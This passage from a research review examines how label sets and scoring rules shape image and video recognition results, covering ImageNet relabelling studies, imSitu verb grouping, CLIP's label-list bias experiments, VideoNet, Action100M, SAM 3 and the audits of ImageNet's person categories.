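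| Beyer | 2020 | 50,000 | 14.9% |
| Shankar | 2020 | 20,000 | 18.3% |
| Tsipras | 2020 | 10,000 | 21.6% |
| Volkov | 2026 | 50,000 | 33.3% |

Northcutt's team looked only at photographs whose labels an algorithm had flagged as suspect, so the team's share is a poor guide to ImageNet as a whole. The other four shares still range from 15% to 33%.

Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher share to their initial rule of labelling every visible object. The annotators soon ran into objects a few dozen pixels wide. One photograph of a hot-air balloon contained a tiny minivan and its wheels, which people could only recognise by zooming in and guessing from the context. The labels then depended on how hard each annotator had looked. The team changed the rule during the work, so that annotators labelled only what a person notices on first viewing. The published labels probably still contain some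 objects labelled before the change. The new rule also depends on judgement, since two people may notice different things.

Overlapping categories also add labels. A wall clock with hands is both a "wall clock" and an "analog clock", and a woollen cardigan is both "cardigan" and "wool". The annotators had to record both labels in such cases, but they treated near-synonyms such as "laptop" and "notebook" as one category.

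*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared the 2020 relabelling with ReImageNet photograph by photograph. The old labels are wrong for 11.1% of photographs under ReImageNet, leaving out those its annotators were unsure about, and for 15.7% under the 2020 labels. The two agree on whether the old label is right for 86% of photographs, but chance alone would produce about 77% agreement at these error rates, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.4. The figures also imply that the old label is wrong under both for only about 6% of photographs. Estimates of how much of ImageNet is mislabelled are therefore less reliable than they look, and claims that a particular photograph is mislabelled are less reliable still.

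### Errors in datasets derived from ImageNet

Researchers have built many harder or more varied test sets from ImageNet, by reusing its photographs or collecting new ones for the same categories. Volkov and colleagues estimated the label errors in six of these sets without relabelling anything. They took the pictures on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer and counted how often that answer contradicted the label. It did so for 2% to 5% of these pictures in ImageNet with the new labels, depending on which categories they included, and for 5% to 15% in the six derived sets. They attribute the excess to wrong labels.

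For ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs that an older classifier got wrong, the excess is 433 wrong labels, or 5.8%. Volkov and colleagues call such figures lower bounds. But the method assumes that the two models make the same mistake no more often on the derived set than on ImageNet, which is doubtful for photographs chosen because a model got them wrong.

Guo had a person label 200 ImageNet-A photographs without seeing any model's answers. Of the 140 the person could decide, 10% had a wrong label, with a margin of error from 5% to 16%. This rate fits the lower bound, but it is no worse than ImageNet's.

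Wrong labels are much more common in ImageNet-Hard than in ImageNet-A. ImageNet-Hard consists of pictures that an image-text model could not classify however they were cropped, but a model can also appear to fail because the label is wrong. Guo ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs and found 1,892 that all of them got wrong. Of those with a clear new annotation, 61% had been labelled wrongly. About half of ImageNet-Hard comes from ImageNet, and 32% of the ImageNet pictures in it that Guo could check have no correct label. ImageNet-A may have fewer wrong labels because people selected clear photographs of single objects from those the models got wrong.

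### Scores when several answers count as right

A scoring rule that accepts other labels in addition to the old one can never lower a model's score. So a higher score under such a rule is not by itself evidence that the old labels made the model's score unfairly low.

Guo tested how much this matters on the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard. Adding the new labels to the old ones raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. On the pictures that contain an ImageNet category, accepting only the new labels raised it from 64.3% to 65.3%, which could be due to chance. About a quarter of the model's earlier mistakes became correct under the new labels alone, but about an eighth of its earlier correct answers became wrong. Nearly all of the eight-point gain from adding labels therefore came from continuing to accept old labels that were wrong.

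ReImageNet drops wrong old labels, so its scores can fall as well as rise, but it still marks a model right for naming any labelled object in a crowded photograph. Where a photograph has several labels, GPT-5.4 named the largest labelled object 51% of the time and any of the labelled objects 77% of the time. Its score was about the same for photographs with one label (78%), two labels (77%) and six or more (79%). Volkov and colleagues think that crowded scenes are harder, which offsets the advantage of having more acceptable answers.

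They also tested the models on 38,628 crops of photographs, each containing a single labelled object, so that every picture had one right answer. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 77.8%, and that of the large SigLIP 2 from 89.0% to 78.9%, which put SigLIP 2 ahead. Cropping removes context as well as other objects, so this doesn't isolate the effect of multiple labels, but the order of the best models does depend on the scoring rule.

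### Grouping verbs in imSitu

imSitu gives each of its 126,102 photographs a single verb from its list of 504, so a model that answers "teaching" for a picture labelled "lecturing" scores zero.

Yao, Jarvis and Jiang (2025), in *Towards Robust Evaluation of Visual Activity Recognition*, used software to group verbs that mean the same thing in a given picture:

1. They asked a multimodal language model, Llama-3.2-90B, to pick every verb on the list that described each picture, and added the original verb if the model had left it out.
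2. A smaller Llama model turned each pairing of a picture and a verb into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that similar pairings got similar numbers.
3. For each verb, a clustering algorithm sorted its pictures into separate senses. "Drawing" at an easel might end up apart from "drawing" on a classroom board.
4. The algorithm then merged senses of different verbs that lay close together, such as "lecturing" and "teaching". This produced 655 groups.

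A model's answer counts as right if it belongs to any group that contains the picture. Each picture fell into 3.6 groups on average, or 4.4 when GPT-4o mini picked the verbs. One photograph belonged to groups for "assembling" (the task), "kneeling" (the person's posture) and "placing" (what the hands are doing).

The researchers' best model trained on imSitu scored 56.0% with exact matching and 72.1% with the groups. Synonyms accounted for 5.4 points of the increase, and verbs that describe a different aspect of the picture accounted for the other 10.7. Accepting only WordNet synonyms raised the score to 58.4%, so relying on WordNet would have missed most of the other valid answers.

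Grouping can also accept wrong answers, so Yao and colleagues judged the models' answers to 100 random pictures by hand. Their best model scored 82% by hand, 79% by the groups and 62% by exact matching. The groups were less accurate for GPT-4o mini, which had no training on imSitu. When it chose from the list of verbs, it scored 56% by hand, 39% by the groups and 16% by exact matching, so the groups still missed many acceptable answers. They also accepted some wrong ones, such as "carting" for a picture of someone cycling.

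The researchers also tried GPT-4o as a judge. It was too lenient overall, giving the best model 90%. But in three of its four runs, its chance-corrected agreement with the human verdicts on individual answers was slightly higher than the groups'. These comparisons are rough because they use only 100 pictures, and it isn't clear that the groups are better at judging a single answer.

### People choosing several verbs

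*The Demon is in Ambiguity* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, August 2025) relabelled imSitu's 25,200 test pictures by hand. Two annotators first chose from all 504 verbs for 500 pictures, but this was too slow to repeat on the whole set. For the rest, software shortlisted the 100 most likely verbs for each picture, and eight annotators marked every verb that applied. Judging by the trial, cutting the list to 100 verbs lost about 2% of the labels that people would have chosen. The pictures ended up with an average of 4.74 verbs each and a maximum of 21.

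This fits reasonably well with the estimate from Yao and colleagues, although people made the final choice here. The annotators went back and removed labels that seemed inconsistent with how the original dataset used a verb, so the new labels partly follow the original usage.

Lin and colleagues reported two scores for each model, top-1 accuracy on the old labels and mean average precision on the new ones. Mean average precision is calculated by ranking the pictures by the model's score for a verb, measuring how near the top the pictures that show the verb come, and averaging over all the verbs. The two scores are on different scales, so the gap between them is not meaningful, but the order of the models on each can be compared.

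| Training method | Top-1 accuracy, old labels | Mean average precision, new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one correct verb per picture | 48.6% | 53.8% |
| An existing method that allows for missing labels | 40.3% | 54.6% |
| Lin and colleagues' method | 48.3% | 57.0% |

The existing method scores eight points lower than standard training on the old labels but slightly higher on the new ones. A researcher choosing between them by top-1 accuracy would have picked standard training, which is worse at finding all the verbs that apply.

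### Who and what made the new labels

All seven ReImageNet annotators came from Europe (Czechia, Ukraine, Greece and Latvia). Volkov and colleagues give the abaya, a loose robe that many Muslim women wear, as an example of a category the annotators did not know and had to study online. The annotators' shared background probably matters little for most objects, and it would not explain a five-point rise across 1,000 categories. It could matter for clothing, food and household objects, but the team did not compare its labels with labels from annotators elsewhere.

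The more serious worry is that models helped make the labels used to score models. Beyer and colleagues could add only labels that some model had proposed, and a wrong label stayed if all the models agreed with it. ReImageNet's annotators saw a model's suggestions from the start, and earlier experiments found that proposed labels can sway people's answers, depending on the kind of object. A later round of checking, still under way when Volkov and colleagues published, uses suggestions from multimodal language models.

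Kisel and colleagues ran such a round on the photographs where their new labels disagreed with the old ones. They showed annotators four anonymous answers in random order: the old label, the new label, and the answers from GPT-4o and SigLIP 2. In about half of the cases where GPT-4o had disagreed with the new label, the annotators switched to its answer or added it. GPT-4o's accuracy on these photographs rose from 34% to 55%. Some of this gain must be real correction, since the annotators didn't know which answers came from models, but some may be the effect of seeing a plausible answer.

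The main comparison used the labels from before the annotators saw GPT-4o's answers, so the model's six-point gain does not depend on any changes they made afterwards.

imSitu's verb groups have a similar problem, because Llama models supplied the verbs and the numbers, and the best model scored with them was also built on Llama. It gained 16.1 points from the grouping. A model built on CLIP gained 15.3 and one built on an older image classifier 12.7, so the family connection probably explains little of the rise.

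Relabelling also leaves the old list of categories in place. The Prague annotators rewrote names and definitions but did not add categories, and they kept photographs that people had collected for the old list by 2012. For one picture, GPT-4o answered "seagull", which is not an ImageNet category, and the new label is "albatross". The 3.8% of photographs with no valid category are those for which nothing on the list fits, so the figure excludes photographs whose best available label is a poor one.

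imSitu gives a rough idea of how narrow a list can be. When Yao and colleagues let the smaller Llama model describe pictures in up to five verbs of its own, as many as half of the pictures got no verb from the list of 504, although the researchers thought that the models' free answers were often reasonable.

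## Experiments that change the labels a model learns or may choose

Relabelling a test set changes a model's score but not its answers. To find out whether labels affect the answers, researchers have to change the labels a model learns from, or the list of labels it chooses from, and test it again. Changing the list is the cleaner experiment because the model and the pictures can stay the same.

### Adding one word to CLIP's list

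CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, suits this kind of experiment because users type in their own categories and the model picks the one that best fits the picture. Adding a category takes a few seconds and no training.

*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) tested how CLIP classified 10,000 portraits from FairFace, a collection labelled by race, sex and age. The model could choose from 14 labels combining seven racial groups with two sexes, or from seven that no portrait could justify: "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". CLIP gave 4.9% of the portraits a non-human label. The rate was 14.4% for Black people and no more than 7.6% for any other racial group. CLIP gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women.

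People under 20 received crime-related labels and non-human labels more often than older people did. The researchers then added "child" to the list of labels and classified the same portraits again. The table gives the share of people in five of the age groups who received a crime-related or non-human label.

| Age of the person | Original list | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
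| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

Adding the label "child" halved the rate at which CLIP labelled teenagers "criminal" or "animal" and barely changed the rate for adults. Nothing else differed between the two runs, so the added label caused the drop. CLIP's scores for "criminal" and "animal" stayed the same, but "child" scored higher on many of the portraits. The original rate was probably high because the ordinary categories described men and women, and none of them fitted a twelve-year-old well.

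Adding "child" to the labels did not change the model's associations, though. CLIP learned from unfiltered pairs of images and text, and *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced it, acknowledges that the model picked up many social biases from them. A developer who had included "child" from the start would have seen a much smaller problem in the same model. Agarwal and colleagues broke this comparison down only by age, so it does not show whether the gap between Black people and other groups narrowed.

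The probability threshold for accepting a label also matters. In another test, the researchers gave CLIP photographs of members of the US Congress and a list of 300 occupations, and kept every label that passed the threshold. At 4%, the most likely labels for both sexes included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

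### Short lists, long lists and free answers

A multimodal language model can label a photograph by choosing from a list in its prompt or by answering in its own words. Kisel and colleagues compared the two methods on ImageNet photographs. They also varied the list given to GPT-4o, using 625 photographs, one from each category they had relabelled. GPT-4o chose the original ImageNet label 99.6% of the time when the other options were three random categories, and 90.7% when they were three categories that another model tended to confuse with the right answer. With all 1,000 categories in the prompt, it chose the original label 74.7% of the time.

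All three tests used the same model, photographs and standard of correctness. Many benchmarks for multimodal models offer four options, so their scores can greatly overstate how well a model names things, and by how much depends on who chose the incorrect options.

For free answers, Kisel and colleagues asked the models to name what they saw and gave a few examples to show the right level of detail. Software then matched each answer to the nearest ImageNet category name. Even when the models were given a list of names, they sometimes gave answers that weren't on it. The table therefore gives two scores for the test with the full list, one that counts off-list answers as wrong and one that matches them to the nearest name. All the scores use the new labels.

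| Model | From the list, off-list answers wrong | From the list, off-list answers matched | Free answers, matched | Share of answers off the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 52.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.4% | 74.4% | 76.7% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 82.4% | 77.6% | 5.3% |
| InternVL3.5 | 72.4% | 72.6% | 68.2% | 0.9% |

The two models that strayed most from the list did better without it, while the two that mostly kept to it did better with it. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a fixed list can make a model look better or worse at recognising things.

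The models most often gave answers outside the list when annotators had found nothing from the list in the photograph. GPT-4o did so for 16.4% of these photographs and LLaVA-OneVision for 42.5%, which may be reasonable when no listed category fits. GPT-4o still chose a listed category for about five in six of these photographs, because the prompt had told it to.

Yao and colleagues ran a similar comparison, testing models with and without a list of imSitu's 504 verbs. A small Llama model matched the original label 25.3% of the time with the list and 7.4% without it. When answering freely, it gave no usable verb for as many as half of the pictures. GPT-4o mini did slightly better without the list, rising from 17.3% to 20.0%. The researchers also judged answers to 100 pictures by hand and found the same pattern. Without the list, the small Llama model fell from 47% to 26%, and GPT-4o mini rose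 from 56% to 61%.

Yao and colleagues discarded any free-form answer that was not among the 504 verbs, so much of the Llama model's fall probably reflects discarded answers rather than poor recognition. Its answers from the list were not very reliable either. It sometimes refused the task or repeated all 504 verbs.

### When none of the labels is right

One remedy for an incomplete list of labels is to add a "none" option. *Learning to Deny* (Abdullah, Azad and Rawat, 2026) tested whether models use it. Its clips show the usual people, objects and place for an action in UCF101, an older dataset of 101 human actions, but not the action itself. In one, a person is near a piano but does not play it. In another, basketball players dribble and pass, but nobody dunks. The models chose from eleven descriptions, including the missing action and "None".

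On clips where the action happens, most of the models were right more than 90% of the time. On clips where it does not, most scored between 20% and 35%, and the best, VideoLLaMA3-7B, scored 51.5%. GPT-4o mini scored 90.1% when the action happened and 21.5% when it did not. Guessing would give about 9%, so the models were not answering at random. They mostly picked the action that the scene suggested.

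Letting a model reason at length before answering had mixed effects. It raised Ovis2.5-9B's score from 34.1% to 40.4%, but the reasoning version of Kimi-VL scored 20.9%, compared with 29.6% for the ordinary version. Most of these models are small, and stronger ones have appeared since.

Abdullah and colleagues attribute the false answers to the training data. The standard datasets consist almost entirely of clips in which the labelled action takes place, so a model can do well by learning that a person at a piano means "playing piano", without checking whether the fingers are moving. Prompts that set out how the people, objects and movements in a scene relate to one another substantially reduced the false answers, at least for models that were good enough with language to follow them.

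### Labels as words and labels as numbers

Multimodal language models generate an answer one word or part of a word at a time, so the wording of the labels can affect what they learn. Pang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, trained the same models on the same videos and labels in two ways. One version generated the text of the label, such as "add onion". The other had a new final layer that scored each label, as a conventional classifier does, and did not use the label's wording.

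In tests of recognition in streaming video, the version that picked a label did better on all four datasets than the version that wrote one. The gap was widest on EPIC-KITCHENS, where a model built on a small version of Llama scored 23.2 when it picked a label and 16.7 when it wrote one, on a scale of 0 to 100 that balances missed actions against false alarms. On another dataset, THUMOS'14, the scores were 57.8 and 56.9.

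Pang and colleagues attribute the gap to labels that share words. "Add onion" and "add rice" begin with the same word, and the model that wrote its answers was more likely to confuse such pairs. They tested this explanation by replacing each label with a single new symbol, so that no two labels overlapped. The two versions then became equivalent. Kitchen labels combine a few verbs with a few dozen common nouns, which is probably why the kitchen model was affected most.

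A model that picks from a fixed layer is again limited to a closed list, and it also loses what it could have learned from the words about how actions are related. Pang and colleagues got their best results by training a model both to pick labels and to write them, then using only the layer that picks. On COIN, a set of instructional videos, this was on average 2.5 points more accurate than having the model write the labels.

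### When finer labels should help

A finer list of labels pushes a model to learn small differences. Two figure-skating jumps, the flip and the Salchow, look alike except that the skater uses the toe pick of the blade to take off in a flip. The label "flip" trains a model not to predict "Salchow", just as "cut" trained it not to predict "peel" on the carrot clip. If the scheme merges both jumps into "jump", training doesn't push the model to detect the use of the toe pick.

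Finer categories also have fewer examples each. Dividing 10,000 clips among ten categories gives each 1,000 on average, while dividing them among 1,000 categories gives each ten. Finer labels should therefore help most when a test depends on the distinctions they add and there are enough clips to learn them from, and least when the objects in the scene are already enough to identify the answer.

### VideoNet

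Most older video datasets have broad categories. ActivityNet, for example, has a single category for rock climbing. One model scores 95.9% on ActivityNet and 92.1% on Kinetics-400. *VideoNet* (Yadav, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 1,000 specialist actions in 37 domains, including 22 bouldering actions.

The researchers began with seven broad categories, from food and medicine to sport. Within each, they looked for domains with plenty of video online and trustworthy material by experts. They took the actions from expert sources, such as a respected skateboarding blog, and asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to suggest more. A language model flagged possible duplicates, which the researchers reviewed. Where the list had both a general action and its varieties, such as "dunk" and "windmill dunk", they kept only the varieties. They dropped any action with too few videos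 online.

The final list in *VideoNet* has 55 kinds of knot, 50 yo-yo tricks and 54 actions from American football, but four from woodworking. The only dances it covers are ballet, break dance, salsa, tap and the Indian classical dance Bharatanatyam. An earlier draft had 1,087 actions in 38 domains, including fencing. That draft listed 38 crochet actions and the final version has 15, so even a list drawn from experts depends a good deal on what its makers choose to include.

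Annotators without specialist knowledge then found the clips. In a pilot, people who saw only the names of the actions made many mistakes, so the researchers had Claude search the web and write plain-language definitions. For each action, one annotator found seven clips from different videos. Three others voted on whether each clip showed the action, and another corrected the start and end times if needed. This left five clips per action. Experts, or people the researchers trained when they could find no expert, checked 620 clips from seven domains and judged 97.6% of them correct.

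In the main test, a model receives a video clip and picks one of four actions from the same domain. Language models chose the three wrong options to look as much like the right one as possible. Always guessing the same letter would score 25.5%. The table gives the accuracy of four models, one of them before and after extra training.

| Category | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Molmo2-4B | Molmo2-4B after training on labelled clips |
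|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 78.5% | 81.9% | 42.2% | 44.8% | 66.4% |
| Crafts | 83.9% | 74.1% | 44.8% | 35.7% | 59.8% |
| Dance | 58.6% | 54.7% | 32.7% | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| Food | 94.1% | 92.5% | 74.5% | 74.7% | 69.4% |
| Hobbies | 61.9% | 60.3% | 40.2% | 40.2% | 52.1% |
| Medical | 80.3% | 77.1% | 60.6% | 59.0% | 64.9% |
| Sports | 65.7% | 67.6% | 43.7% | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| All | 69.9% | 68.0% | 45.0% | 42.0% | 53.5% |

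Gemini 3 Flash (68.7%) and GPT-5 (67.6%) scored close to the other two closed models, whose developers do not publish their weights. The other open models, InternVL3.5-8B (44.1%) and Molmo2-8B (44.9%), scored close to Qwen. The open models tested are small, so size probably explains much of the gap between the groups. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which probably score higher.

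Food was the easiest category for every model before the extra training. Yadav and colleagues suggest that a model can recognise some food actions from an object alone, such as an air fryer. Dance was the hardest category for every model.

#### Examples in the prompt

In a simpler version, the model had to classify whether a clip showed a named action, and the right answer was "yes" half the time. The researchers then put up to three labelled example clips in the prompt, which gave the model more information about the label without changing the model itself.

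| | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.0% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.4% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 | 72.9% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.3% | 66.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 57.4% | 60.5% |
| Non-experts with written definitions | 69.1% | 82.7% |

The models gained about three points on average from the examples, and the people gained 13.6. The human scores are majority votes of three people on a sample of 698 questions, so a single person would probably score a little lower, but the difference between the gains is too large for that to explain.

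Written definitions raised people's scores by 4.5 points but barely raised those of the closed models. Yadav and colleagues infer that these models can already define a flip jump but have trouble matching the definition to the movement. If that is right, better names and definitions would do little for the strongest models, though people who label clips do need them.

#### Training on labelled clips

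The researchers also collected training clips, which they needed to label without paying people. Gemini 2.5 Flash was good at finding when an action happened but poor at naming it, so they used it only to mark the start and end. They took the name from the video's title or from what someone said in it. Their strictest rule accepted a clip only if the title named an action and Gemini had found just one clip in the video. This rule produced about 162,000 clips.

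Training on these clips raised Molmo2-4B from 42.0% to 53.5%, above all the 8B models. A looser rule, which accepted any clip where someone spoke the action's name within a second of it, gave about three times as many clips but a score of only 48.2%. Cleaner labels generally mattered more than extra clips, but juggling was an exception. The strict rule left only 348 juggling clips, against 1,582 under the loose one, and the model trained on the larger set scored higher (49.0% against 45.2%).

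The pattern of gains fits the argument about finer labels. Crafts, dance and beauty each rose by more than 20 points, and sports by less than 6. Food fell by 5.3 points, perhaps because the model already recognised food actions from the objects, so labels that might be wrong could have helped little.

Besides changing the labels, this experiment gave the model a great deal of new video and practice on questions about it. A stricter test would train one copy of the model on clips with broad labels, such as "skateboarding", and another on the same clips with the names of the tricks. Without that test, we can't say how many of the 11.5 points came from the finer names.

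### Where open-vocabulary models get their phrases

A model trained on free text learns from phrases rather than a fixed list of labels, and language models now write many of those phrases.

Chen, Kasarla and colleagues, in *Action100M*, describe a dataset of 147 million labelled video segments that software made from start to finish. The pipeline has three stages:

1. A video model splits each video into segments, and those into shorter segments, wherever the content changes.
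2. One model describes a still frame from each of the shortest segments, and another describes the longer ones. The instruction to the second is "Describe this video in detail."
3. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, reads the descriptions with the video's title, its accompanying text and a transcript where there is one. It writes a short action phrase, a longer one, the person performing the action and two captions, then revises them over three rounds.

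The language model writes the phrases without access to the video. It marked 3.23% of the segments "N/A", mostly introductions, advertisements and requests to subscribe.

The nested segments let one moment have more than one label. A moment in a video about almond butter can belong to both a short segment about pressing the nuts down and a long one about making the butter. Nesting doesn't help when two names fit the same segment equally well, because each segment gets only one short action phrase.

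The vocabulary also reflects where the videos came from. Chen and colleagues used 1.2 million instructional videos from an existing collection, which covered 12 categories of the how-to site WikiHow and left out abstract ones such as relationships and finance. Cooking and crafts dominate, and "speak to camera" appears far too often. They grouped similar phrases and sampled evenly from the groups, so that rare actions appeared more often in training. This improved recognition, and a small number of broad groups worked better than no grouping.

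SAM 3, a model from Meta, finds and outlines every object that matches a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus". Its first training phrases came from model-written captions, which software split into noun phrases (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, *SAM 3*, 2025). Later, a system built on Llama proposed phrases. For rarer things, the researchers used the text that websites attach to images and a catalogue of 22.4 million concepts based on Wikidata, the database that supports Wikipedia. People, and later models trained on their decisions, checked whether the outlines were good and whether any object was missing. The main training set has 4 million different phrases.

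Carion and colleagues treat ambiguity as unavoidable once any phrase is allowed. "Mouse" may mean an animal or a device, people disagree about what counts as "large", and a "mirror" may or may not include its frame. They deal with this in several ways:

- Annotators may reject a phrase that is too vague or that nobody could point to in a picture.
- On the most carefully labelled part of the test set, three people annotate each phrase separately, and a model's answer counts against whichever of the three it matches best.
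- The model has a component for handling phrases with more than one reading.

The test keeps all three annotations, which preserves disagreements that most datasets would settle by a vote. But rejecting vague phrases makes the data cleaner than the requests real users will type. On this part of the test, SAM 3 scored 54.1 out of 100 and people scored 72.8.

### Whether free text removes the problem

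Free-text labels remove the hard limit of a closed list, because nobody has to decide in advance which actions, such as peeling a carrot, get a category. A model trained on Action100M's phrases correctly classified 21.8% of EPIC-KITCHENS clips without training on that dataset's labels, compared with 6.4% for the best image-text model that Chen and colleagues tested.

Captions reflect their writers' choices about what to mention, an effect researchers call reporting bias. Hardly anyone would caption a photograph "man breathing", for example, and Berger and Ponti found that captions mentioned visible jewellery only 7% of the time.

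During training, these omissions act much like labels. CLIP learns to score each picture's own caption above the captions of other pictures. Suppose 100 photographs show a necklace and seven captions mention it. If one of those seven captions is compared with the other 93 photographs, CLIP is trained to treat it as the wrong caption for all of them, even though the word "necklace" fits. The model can still learn what a necklace looks like, but it learns something closer to "a necklace that someone would mention".

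Captions probably teach models less about actions than about objects, because a caption can name the people and things in a scene and leave the reader to guess what they are doing. Yao and colleagues tested how much CLIP's scores for matching pictures to captions depend on verbs. They wrote a correct caption for each imSitu picture and then replaced only the verb, so that a man kneading clay in a garage became a man eating it. The average score fell from 27.4 to 26.0, although scores for correct captions typically varied by about 3.5 from one picture to another. A random verb gave an average of 26.2. These averages don't show how often the correct caption scored higher for a particular picture, but the scores clearly depended mostly on the nouns. When CLIP ranked all 504 verbs for each picture, it put the original label first for about a quarter of them.

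A model that describes every segment in detail should leave out less than a person writing a caption for friends, though such models also learn from text that people wrote and may have inherited some of the same habits of omission. In a controlled comparison, Chen and colleagues started from the same partly trained model and continued training it on different kinds of text about video. The short action phrases from their pipeline improved action recognition more than labels that a smaller model had written directly from the video. Ego4D's short descriptions, which people wrote about first-person video, helped a great deal with first-person video but not elsewhere, so what the model learned again depended on what the writers had watched.

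Captions almost never mention what is absent. Carion and colleagues tried to make up for this by pairing each training picture with phrases for things that were not in it, choosing ones that SAM 3 was likely to accept by mistake. They trained versions of the model with different numbers of these phrases per picture.

| Absent phrases per picture | Knowing whether the thing is there (1 is perfect) | Finding and outlining it (100 is perfect) |
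|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 62.4 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 62.9 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 62.4 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 62.8 |

The extra labels made the model much better at recognising that something was missing, while its outlines stayed about as accurate. Five phrases per picture gave most of the benefit. SAM 3 accepts only nouns, so the experiment does not cover actions. However, the clips of people sitting near pianos without playing them suggest that video models need the same kind of label.

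## Labels for people and failures of deployed systems: audits and case reports

Researchers could rerun CLIP with "child" added to its labels, but they can't rerun a road accident or ten years of image collection. Most of the evidence about categories outside the laboratory therefore comes from audits of published label lists and investigations of single events. These can show that a harm happened, or could happen, and often how. They are a poor guide to how common the harm is, because people tend to investigate a system after something has gone wrong and to audit a list they already suspect.

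### The people in ImageNet

ImageNet's competition list has only three categories of person, but the full dataset had more than 2,800, taken from WordNet like its other categories. In September 2019 the academic Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen published *Excavating AI*, an essay on these categories. The labels they found included slurs and judgements of character. A child in sunglasses was labelled "failure, loser, non-starter", and a pregnant woman asleep in an aeroplane seat was labelled "snob". Assistant professors and associate professors had separate categories, though a person's face doesn't show their academic rank. The photographs came from image search engines, so most of the people in them presumably didn't know they were in the dataset.

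The pair also built ImageNet Roulette, a website where visitors could upload a photograph to see which label a model trained only on the person categories would give them. Paglen, in *ImageNet Roulette*, calls it a provocation. It showed how such a model would label people, but not that any working product did so. As Wired (2019) pointed out, models used in practice have typically been trained on the competition list.

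Some of ImageNet's creators had meanwhile begun their own review. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) explain in *Towards Fairer Datasets* that in 2009 the team had dropped every category labelled in WordNet as offensive, derogatory, pejorative or a slur, but had missed many other offensive ones. They asked twelve graduate students from four countries to flag any category that was offensive in itself or might offend when applied to someone, such as "orphan" or "Zen Buddhist". Crowd workers then rated how easily they could picture each remaining category, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). "Rock star" scored 4.86, "job candidate" 2.64 and "hobbyist" 1.20. The researchers recommended training models only on categories that scored at least 4.

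| Person categories | Number | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 |
| All | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |

Only about one category in 18 passed both tests. The exact numbers depend on who the raters were and what cutoff the researchers chose. How easily people can picture a category is also an imperfect measure of whether a photograph can show it. "Daughter" scored the maximum of 5, perhaps because some raters have daughters, although nothing in a photograph shows that a woman is somebody's daughter. Unfamiliar words scored low. "Cotter", a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, got 1.70, while the more familiar "peasant" got 3.36.

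### Why an invisible quality makes a bad label

Suppose one person in ten is a vegetarian and nothing in a portrait shows who is. The best a model could do is give every portrait a 10% chance of showing a vegetarian, which is useless for recognition. If the training photographs of vegetarians mostly show people eating salad, however, the model will appear to do much better because it has learned to recognise salad.

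Yang and colleagues describe how ImageNet came to represent some groups of people by stereotypes. Search engines return the most distinctive pictures for a word, even if it names something that is usually invisible, so a search for "Bahamian" tends to return people in traditional costume. Workers tend to confirm proposed labels, so with enough candidates some of these pictures are voted into the category. A model trained on them learns to recognise the costume and would miss most Bahamians, who wear ordinary clothes.

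High accuracy does not show that a label is sound. The researchers trained a classifier on 143 of the categories that the students had judged safe. Its accuracy was 63.8% on the categories people could easily picture and 53.0% on the others, but the correlation between ease of picturing and accuracy was only 0.23. "Ancient", a person who lived in ancient times, scored 89% even though no photographs of such people exist, because the search had returned old artefacts, which are easy to tell apart from people.

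Categories that people can picture have a milder form of the same fault. ImageNet's beekeepers are nearly all standing among bees, and its mothers are mostly holding children. Yang and colleagues wonder whether "basketball player" should become a label for a person interacting with a basketball. That would help, because an annotator can check in the picture what someone is doing, but not their occupation or role, which depends on their life outside it.

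### Removals and replies

Crawford and Paglen report that in January 2019, before their essay appeared, about 1.2 million photographs of people became inaccessible on ImageNet's servers, with a notice about maintenance. Links to the original pictures still worked that September. Yang and colleagues planned to delete the 1,593 unsafe categories and to mark others that were hard to picture. They also had workers label the gender, skin colour and age of people in the remaining photographs. They decided that publishing those labels would be unethical, and planned a tool that would let users rebalance a category without seeing the labels.

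The Art Newspaper (2019) reported that Crawford and Paglen welcomed the plan as a first step but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would solve the deeper problem. In the essay, they also warn that taking a dataset offline does not remove existing copies and makes it harder to trace the source of a model's faults.

Michael Lyons replied to "Excavating AI" in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020). He had helped create JAFFE, one of the datasets the essay criticised, which consists of photographs of ten Japanese women posing seven facial expressions. Lyons objects that the essay treats collections as one kind of thing when they differ in origin, purpose, consent and terms of use. This is a fair complaint about the essay's general claims, since we can't draw conclusions about JAFFE from ImageNet's labels. It does not weaken the findings about ImageNet, whose own creators judged more than half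 of its person categories unfit to keep, though they had reason to defend the dataset.

Crawford and Paglen argue more broadly that no neutral way of labelling people exists, so deleting bad words cannot fix the problem. Counting categories can't show whether this is true, but the ratings do show large differences between labels, and one like "skier" is much easier to defend than "snob".

### Race in face datasets

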